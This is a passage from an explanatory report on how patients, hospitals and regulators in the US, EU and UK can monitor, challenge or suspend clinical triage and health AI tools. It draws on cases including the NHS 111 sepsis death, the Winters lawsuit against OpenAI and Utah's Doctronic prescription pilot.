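Patients rarely complain about a triage algorithm itself, because they would have to know it was being used. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety. This applies to the 2024 records request that found no complaints about Kaiser's call times. The four primary care studies mentioned earlier are also weak evidence of safety, because they did not systematically measure harm.

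Some harm comes to light only after a death. William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, died of sepsis in December 2014, the day after his mother phoned NHS 111. NHS England's investigation, published in January 2016, found that a doctor taking the call would probably have recognised his cries as those of a child in distress. The adviser who took it was following a computer script that was not sensitive enough to the warning signs of sepsis. The investigation also found that GPs had missed earlier chances to help him.

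Such an investigation can trace a single case in far more detail than any audit and can identify a fault that affects other callers. But this one took over a year, and it happened because a child had died. Patients who waited too long but recovered seldom get an investigation. A single case also can't show how often the software makes the same mistake.

Patients can ask a court to halt a tool. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, spent weeks asking ChatGPT about his symptoms before he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in July 2025. He survived. According to Austria, his legal complaint alleges that the chatbot described a new tenderness as "not something dangerous". His lawyers want a court to pause OpenAI's health products, including ChatGPT Health, until independent auditors have examined them.

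Winters sued on 22 July 2026, and the next day OpenAI made ChatGPT Health broadly available in the United States. A lawsuit does not halt a product unless a judge orders a halt. The allegations are only Winters's side of the case, and they concern an earlier version of the chatbot, which had no access to his medical records. To win damages, he would probably have to show that he would have seen a doctor in time if the chatbot had advised him differently.

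Winters at least knew what the software's output was. A patient under-triaged by a hospital algorithm would need the hospital's logs to show what the algorithm recommended, and a lawyer who doesn't know about the algorithm won't ask for them. If the hospital kept only the final triage level, the evidence may no longer exist.

### A seat on the committee

Patients who sit on a governance committee could influence a tool before it harms anyone. They would have most to offer on questions that can't be settled with statistics, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more critically ill patient, since both false alarms and missed cases can harm patients. They could also ask whether the tool works for people who speak little English, and what the hospital tells patients while the tool is suspended.

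A seat on a committee doesn't guarantee patients influence. At Michigan, nine departments hold the votes on a new tool, so a patient could advise the committee but not block its decision. Patient groups also belong to the national Coalition for Health AI, but that gives them no say over a particular hospital's sepsis alert. Researchers leave patients out too. Alamoudi and colleagues state that no patients or members of the public helped design or conduct their review of patient safety.

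Whether patient members change anything is an open question, and their membership alone doesn't answer it. A hospital could help by publishing what they objected to and how the committee responded. A changed threshold or an abandoned purchase would be evidence of influence.

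## What can regulators and the law require or stop?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom can order a triage algorithm off the market if it counts as a medical device, but none is known to have removed one for predicting badly. Their powers mostly apply to the company that makes the software, and a hospital can usually keep using a tool that has got worse without breaking any rule. But from December 2027, hospitals in the EU will be legally required to suspend a high-risk AI system that appears unsafe.

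| | Is a triage algorithm regulated? | Who must monitor it? | Who must be told of serious harm? | Who can order it out of use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes if it is a device, which includes most urgent alerts | Mainly the manufacturer | The manufacturer and, for deaths, the federal regulator | The federal regulator or a court |
| EU, under device law | Usually | The manufacturer | The national device authority | The national device authority |
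| EU, under the AI Act from December 2027 | Yes if it is AI for emergency triage | The manufacturer and the hospital | The manufacturer and a national authority | A national authority, and the hospital must suspend it if it appears unsafe |
| United Kingdom | Usually, but often in the lowest risk class | The manufacturer | The national device regulator | The national device regulator |

### When American triage software is a medical device

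The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a product is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
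3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

Triage software tends to fail the fourth test. The FDA reasons that a clinician making a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning, and that time pressure increases automation bias. Its examples of devices include an alarm for sepsis or stroke, software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings, and an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre. Urgency alone can determine whether a tool counts as a device. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack from a few routine facts can fall outside the device rules, but the same tool is a device if it predicts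 an attack in the next 24 hours.

None of the examples is a tool that suggests an Emergency Severity Index level to a triage nurse. The urgency of the decision is a reason to classify such a tool as a device. A vendor could reply that the nurse has all the same information as the tool and makes the final choice.

Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 guidance loosened the rules. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) stresses that more products can now reach the market without prior FDA review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift. Covington's reading fits triage better. The main relaxation is for software that gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, and it does not extend to time-critical alerts.

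However, the guidance is not binding, and the FDA has not enforced this position consistently. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. Another company, Prenosis, sought authorisation for a sepsis tool and received it in 2024. Hospitals can therefore find both authorised and unauthorised sepsis alerts on the market.

Software that advises patients directly is not exempt from the FDA's rules, although the agency chooses not to enforce them against some low-risk products. A chatbot's regulatory status also depends on its intended use, and OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In July, the month ChatGPT Health became broadly available in the United States, an FDA spokesperson told Perrone (2026) for *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot.

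### Why reports of harm miss bad predictions

An American manufacturer has to tell the FDA, normally within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It also has to report malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. Nurses, doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily.

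These rules suit a pump that delivers ten times the right dose, but they work badly for an algorithm that is expected to be wrong some of the time. In a department with 50 critically ill patients a month, the invented triage tool from earlier misses 10 when it is working normally and 17 or 18 if its sensitivity falls to 65%. Each extra missed patient looks just like the other 10, and staff will probably blame a death in the waiting room on the illness or the crowding. The fault can be seen only in the tool's miss rate, which nobody is required to report.

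If an algorithm's performance falls below what its manufacturer claims, that could legally count as a malfunction. But someone would first have to measure its performance, and American device law does not generally require hospitals to audit their algorithms. If the algorithm is decision support software exempt from device regulation, the reporting duties for devices do not apply.

The same problem limits recalls. The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device, and to tell hospitals to stop using it, if the device would probably cause serious harm or death. Companies nearly always recall products voluntarily before the FDA orders them to, and a software recall often means correcting the product while hospitals keep using it. Missing pulse readings after an upgrade could lead to a recall, because engineers can identify the fault and show that it affects every customer. A slow decline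 in performance at one hospital is much less likely to lead to one, because the vendor can blame the hospital's patients or data.

### The federal label and the discrimination rule

Since January 2025, US federal rules have required hospitals' certified record software to make 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts include who built and paid for the tool, the patients it is meant for, its known risks, how well it performed in tests, and how it should be monitored. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

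Both duties are about to end. On 26 October 2026, the federal health IT office (ONC) finalised a rule, HTI-5, that cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It also eliminates the labels, which the industry calls model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts starting on 1 January 2027, so the labels are still formally required in early December.

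The office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The criticism is fair if few clinicians opened the labels, and a hospital could not have learned from any label how a tool would perform on its own patients. But the labels could help the people who buy and audit software, especially at small hospitals that can't run their own tests.

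The change also makes another federal rule harder to follow. Under a 2024 regulation on discrimination in health care, hospitals that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. This duty has applied since May 2025 and covers nearly every triage algorithm that uses a patient's age. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity, but the duty otherwise stands.

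The labels had to state whether a tool used specific demographic data, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) shows. Hospitals will soon have to find this out without a federal right to the information. The health department's civil rights office enforces the discrimination rule, usually by investigating and negotiating changes. It can ultimately seek to cut off a hospital's federal funds, but that penalty is too drastic to be a practical way to switch off one alert.

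### California's SB 503 and other state laws

California's SB 503 will restore part of what the federal rule removes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, together with AB 1979, the law on clinicians' independent judgement. Both laws define the tools they cover in the same way, so SB 503 would cover most machine-learned triage algorithms.

Under SB 503, developers and hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with a known or foreseeable biased impact on protected groups, and take reasonable steps to reduce the bias. Developers must give hospitals a statement of the tool's intended uses and risks. They must also provide documents on its training data, how they evaluated it and how hospitals should monitor it, with updates after any material change. Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome these disclosures because developers are generally unwilling to share this information.

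The law deals with unequal errors between groups, so a tool that missed a third of critically ill patients in every group could comply with it. If a hospital found that the tool missed critically ill patients far more often when they spoke little English, it would have to act, but it could change the threshold or add a nurse's check instead of suspending the tool.

States can also use general consumer law. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over allegedly misleading claims about the accuracy of an AI product that summarises hospital records. The company agreed to disclose more about its products and did not have to withdraw them. A vendor that exaggerated the sensitivity of a sepsis alert could face a similar case.

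State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, according to Tanner. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told her that nobody knows whether a sepsis algorithm should have to be 95%, 80% or 70% accurate. A legal minimum for accuracy would be a poor safeguard. If 50 of 1,000 patients are critically ill, a tool that never raises an alert is still 95% accurate, because it is right about the other 950. A useful standard would have to specify sensitivity, the number of false alarms and the patients on whom the developer measured them.

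### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, already covers most triage software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a check by an independent body before sale. The manufacturer then has to monitor the software and report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days, or sooner after a death. The authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the product. The regulation counts deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, so in principle it covers dataset shift, but someone still has to notice the decline and link it to a patient's injury.

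The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for the hospital. Its list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which clearly covers a machine-learned tool that sets priorities in an emergency department. The list may not cover a ward sepsis alert, but the alert can still be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent check. The Act's definition of AI excludes decision trees whose rules people wrote entirely by hand, so the Act probably wouldn't cover a system like NHS Pathways.

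Suppose a German hospital uses the invented triage algorithm and an upgrade stops pulse readings from reaching it. Article 26 of the Act would impose these duties:

- Oversight. The hospital must assign people with the training and authority to oversee the tool. The manufacturer, for its part, must design the tool so that they can override it or stop it safely.
- Monitoring. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, watch how the tool performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.
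- Suspension. If the hospital has reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must suspend it and tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay.
- Reporting. After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately tell the manufacturer first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. For tools that are also medical devices, manufacturers report injuries to the authorities mainly under device law.

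The duty to suspend is stronger than anything in American law. A hospital must suspend a tool once it has reason to think there is a risk, even without proof of harm. But EU product law counts only risks beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's purpose. A hospital can therefore compare a flawed tool with the fallback, and may not have to switch it off if staff would do worse without it.

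Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work. This duty doesn't give nurses a veto like the one German works councils have over technology that can monitor staff. It refers to workers who will be "subject to" the system, so a hospital could argue that it doesn't apply to a triage tool because the tool assesses patients, not nurses. That argument would be weak if the tool also logged how quickly each nurse answered its alerts.

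Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation when a decision based largely on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or basic rights. The 70-year-old man who waited at level 3 could ask the hospital what part the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. He could not use Article 86 to change his place in the queue, and an answer that arrived weeks later would mostly be useful for a complaint.

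Hospitals were due to take on most of these duties on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*). The 2027 date covers the Act's list of high-risk uses (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which includes emergency triage. A triage tool that is also a medical device could arguably fall under either date, so a cautious hospital would prepare for the earlier one.

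The postponement covers the chapter that contains Article 26. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk, so patients probably can't rely on it yet.

Even in December 2027, the rules will not cover every tool. Under the 2024 text, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems intended for their use into compliance. A private hospital could therefore run an old triage model for years without these duties, even though old models are the most exposed to dataset shift.

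### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates triage software as a medical device under rules from 2002. Much of this software, including NHS Pathways, falls into Class I, the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers declare their own products compliant.

Since June 2025, manufacturers selling medical devices in Great Britain have faced stricter rules on monitoring them after sale. They need a surveillance plan and must report serious incidents to the MHRA, usually within 15 days. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Clinicians and patients can voluntarily report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. A hospital's own duties come mainly from NHS standards such as DCB0160.

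The MHRA has strong formal powers to halt a product. It can order a company to fix a breach, suspend sales of a device for a limited period, or restrict a device to protect patients, and breaking such an order is a crime. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, can restrict or suspend a provider. It could act against a company that ran an unsafe online triage service, but it does not approve software.

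The MHRA's handling of Babylon Health's chatbot shows how hard it is to use such powers against a symptom checker. David Watkins, a cancer doctor, spent several years publicising cases in which the chatbot seemed to miss warning signs, for example of a heart attack. In a letter that TechCrunch reported in 2021, the MHRA told him that his concerns were valid and that it shared them, but it did not order the chatbot off the market. Part of the difficulty was the law itself, which had allowed Babylon to certify the product as Class I.

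Pending reforms would move much of this software into higher-risk classes, so an independent body would have to check it before sale. That would have required an outside check on Babylon's evidence, but it would do less about a tool that passes the check and gets worse later. In September 2025, the government set up a national commission to advise the MHRA on new rules for AI in health care, with recommendations due in 2026. The MHRA is also testing how to regulate particular AI products through a programme called AI Airlock.

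### A request to suspend: the Utah prescription pilot

The clearest recent attempt by an official medical body to halt a clinical AI system involved prescription renewals rather than triage. On 6 January 2026, Utah made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot asks patients about their health and then recommends whether to renew an existing prescription. The state's AI office can waive laws for such pilots. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

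On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the programme immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and to assess whether the medicine still works. They cited no case of harm.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor still reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. In a second phase, doctors would review renewals soon after the system issued them, and in a third they would check only a random sample. The officials described the board as advisory, and the AI office kept "the absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot".

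The refusal to suspend the pilot was defensible for the first phase, when suspension would have prevented little harm. But the office that could suspend it also had a mandate to run such experiments, and the people with the most medical expertise had no power to stop it. According to Perrone, the office's five-member oversight board for the pilot included no doctors, although the state replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

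The letter may still have had some effect. Officials invited the board to review data from the pilot and began an independent evaluation, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. They also removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. In July, Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon, but in November a clinician was still authorising every request. The public evidence doesn't show whether the board's objections caused the delay.

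About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may agree because of automation bias, and the doctor and the AI could both miss a new stomach ulcer that the patient hasn't mentioned. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Michelle Mello of Stanford has criticised the contract for leaving Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear, according to TechTarget.

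Utah expanded the programme in October by approving three more pilots, which cover refills, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

A triage pilot would be harder to make safe in the same way, because a patient with sepsis can't wait for a doctor's review as a prescription renewal usually can. The closest equivalent to Utah's first phase would be to have a nurse assign every patient's triage level before the software's answer appears. A regulator could then compare the nurse's levels with the software's before allowing the software to act alone.

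### Lighter or stricter rules

In the cases where a triage algorithm was stopped, such as Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts, hospitals or suppliers made the decision. Regulators may have influenced some products privately, and companies may have withdrawn others before anyone ordered them to. But hospitals probably can't rely on a regulator to tell them that a tool is failing.

Supporters of lighter rules argue that delaying a good tool harms patients. Reviews can also slow improvements, such as Epic's second sepsis model. Compliance also costs money, and ONC's rule is expected to save $1.55 billion. Anderson warns that if every state sets its own requirements, technology companies may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, told Perrone that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears.

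The argument for stricter rules is that many hospitals, especially independent ones, do little to test their own models. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the pilot began instead of taking the company's word. The same reasoning applies to a sepsis alert, since one good independent test before sale would cost far less than separate tests at hundreds of hospitals.

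Approval before sale can keep out a poor tool but also delay a good one. The argument for lighter rules is much weaker once a tool is in use. Requiring vendors to tell every customer when a hospital suspends a tool, and why, would not delay any product. Under such a rule, hospitals that switched off Epic's first model could have warned the others.
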